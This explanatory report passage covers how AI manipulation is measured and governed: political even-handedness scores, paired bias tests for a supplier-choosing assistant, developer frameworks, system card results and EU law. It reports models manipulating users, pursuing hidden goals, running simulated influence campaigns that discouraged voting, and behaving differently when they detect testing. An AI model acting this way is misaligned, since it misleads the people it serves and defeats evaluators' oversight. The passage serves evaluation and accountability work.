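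In November 2025, Anthropic published results for 1,350 pairs, which a Claude model had graded. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, gives the scores:

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The small gaps between the top scores mean little because the models had different settings, as AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* points out. Llama 4's low score depends partly on the grader. In a check described in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts and disagreed with the original grader most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what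 the prompt asked.

More recent Claude models have scored about the same. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7.

A high score doesn't rule out manipulation, because a model could pass by writing equally manipulative essays for both sides. A model that argues well for either side on request may still favour one when the user asks for neutral advice, as the manager did.

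Her company could adapt the method to neutral advice. It could ask the assistant to choose between the two bids, then swap the names "Alder" and "Birch" and ask again. The recommended supplier should change, because the better bid now has the other supplier's name on it. If the assistant recommends Alder both times, it is responding to the name rather than the bid. The company should also swap the order of the bids, in case the assistant favours whichever it reads first.

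An assistant that ignores freight for both suppliers could still pass all of this. To test for that, the company could change only the freight terms, so that Alder's price includes freight in one version and excludes it in the other. An assistant that considers the total cost should at least mention the difference.

Unlike a randomised audit, these tests involve no real purchases, so the company can run them on a hundred old bids in an afternoon and repeat them whenever the assistant changes. If the assistant passes all 100, its true failure rate on similar bids could still be about 3%.

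### Google DeepMind's threshold

Some developers have defined a level of manipulative ability that would oblige them to act. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced such a threshold in September 2025. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, contains the current wording. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

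The company commits to assessing a new frontier model before its first public release. It sets an "alert threshold" below the full threshold to give early warning. A model that reaches the full threshold needs safeguards and a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body must approve both before release. After release, the company monitors incidents. It tests later versions only if it judges them meaningfully more capable.

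The threshold is too high for most of the cases a reviewer deals with. An assistant that moved a few contracts a year to the wrong supplier would not cause harm at severe scale. For biological and some other risks, the framework also has a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. It has none for manipulation. It also treats manipulation as misuse, where somebody uses the model to manipulate others. That description doesn't fit an assistant that has learned to mislead its own users because they reward it for doing so.

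The safeguards also don't have to be in place when Google's own staff use the model, because the framework requires them only for external release. The requirement therefore doesn't cover the company's own leaders, whom the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* described as obvious early targets.

Google DeepMind calls the threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and considers social defences viable. Human review is presumably one of those defences, so the framework partly relies on people's ability to catch manipulation, which the experiments in earlier sections call into question. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework more generally for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability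 to outsiders.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. In April 2025, it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations.

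Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which criteria persuasion fails. The last seems the most likely, because influence usually builds slowly and people can change their minds, though changing their minds doesn't help people who have already signed a contract. Persuasion may also fail the measurability criterion. A researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that relying on the terms of service seemed reasonable.

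Google DeepMind's experiments tested a model's influence on people under controlled conditions, which weakens the objection about measurement. They don't remove it entirely, because nobody knows how a change in opinion about a fictional fund translates into severe harm.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even among the "research categories", which cover possible severe risks that don't yet meet the criteria.

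The policy may change again. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, but the reasons it gave concerned hacking, not persuasion (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, still refers to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI's Model Spec, updated in October 2026, now says that models should help users make their own decisions, which would rule out the supplier memo. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. Unlike a threshold, a statement of how a model should behave also doesn't commit the company to delaying a release if a test goes badly.

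### What system cards report

Developers publish the results of many of their tests in system cards, documents released with a new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a companion to that model's card, covers harmful manipulation as one of four main risk areas. Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods behind the report's results and added the counts of tactics. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, along with two other dangerous capabilities, weapons and hacking.

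Anthropic's tests concentrate on elections and on people who want to use Claude for propaganda. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on simulated conversations in which a user tries, step by step, to get help with an influence operation. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time. These tests left out some of the protections Anthropic adds after release. Without those protections, a propagandist who made ten independent attempts on Opus 4.7 would have a 46% chance of getting at least one inappropriate response (1 − 0.94^10), though not every such response would be useful.

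The July system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a new set of election tests with longer conversations. Anthropic found fewer failed and borderline responses than with Opus 4.8. The company also tested whether the model would carry out influence operations on its own.

*Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes an earlier test of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview. The model ran campaigns on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents, and in one scenario it tried to discourage people from voting. Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training, so the test measured what the model could do rather than what it would agree to do.

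These tests matter for fraud and propaganda but have little bearing on the manager's problem. She isn't trying to misuse the assistant, and its memo has nothing to do with politics. A model could refuse every request for propaganda and still leave the freight charge out of a memo. The closest published test to her situation is Google DeepMind's finance experiment, in which people asked a model with a hidden goal for help with a choice.

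OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model behaves as intended, and cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same is true of tests for manipulation.

### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation that uses subliminal techniques or exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only where it causes or is likely to cause "significant harm", as Akbulut and colleagues note. The supplier memo would probably not fall under this ban, because choosing a somewhat worse supplier is hardly the kind of harm the law means.

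This condition also makes it hard to test whether a model breaks the law. Researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm, so Akbulut and colleagues measured much smaller outcomes, such as giving up part of a bonus. Their results can show that a model influences people's choices, but a regulator would still have to argue that the same influence would cause significant harm outside the experiment.

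A voluntary code of practice covers general-purpose models, which developers sell for many different uses. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce. Like Article 5, it defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including through fines.

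The code is more useful to a reviewer than Article 5 because it applies before anyone has suffered harm. But the code makes the model's developer responsible for assessing it, and the developer may never see the instructions that another company later gives the model.

### What changes after release

Companies that build products on a model, known as operators, add their own instructions, which can change how often the model manipulates. Akbulut and colleagues found that the same model used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of replies under one set of instructions and 30.3% under another. A developer's test of the model without the operator's instructions therefore can't show how a particular shopping or office assistant will behave. Software also doesn't reliably detect an operator's hidden goal from conversations. Operators should therefore test the finished product, and a company that buys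 an assistant should run its own paired tests on it.

Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledged this in December 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* ("OpenAI has found a blind spot in AI safety").

Results from one country may not apply in another. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons of India with the UK and the US, but in only 5 of 14 between the UK and the US. In the health and policy experiments, participants in India were more likely to act on the topic, for instance by giving money, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. A developer that tested only opinions, or only people in the UK and the US, would have missed this.
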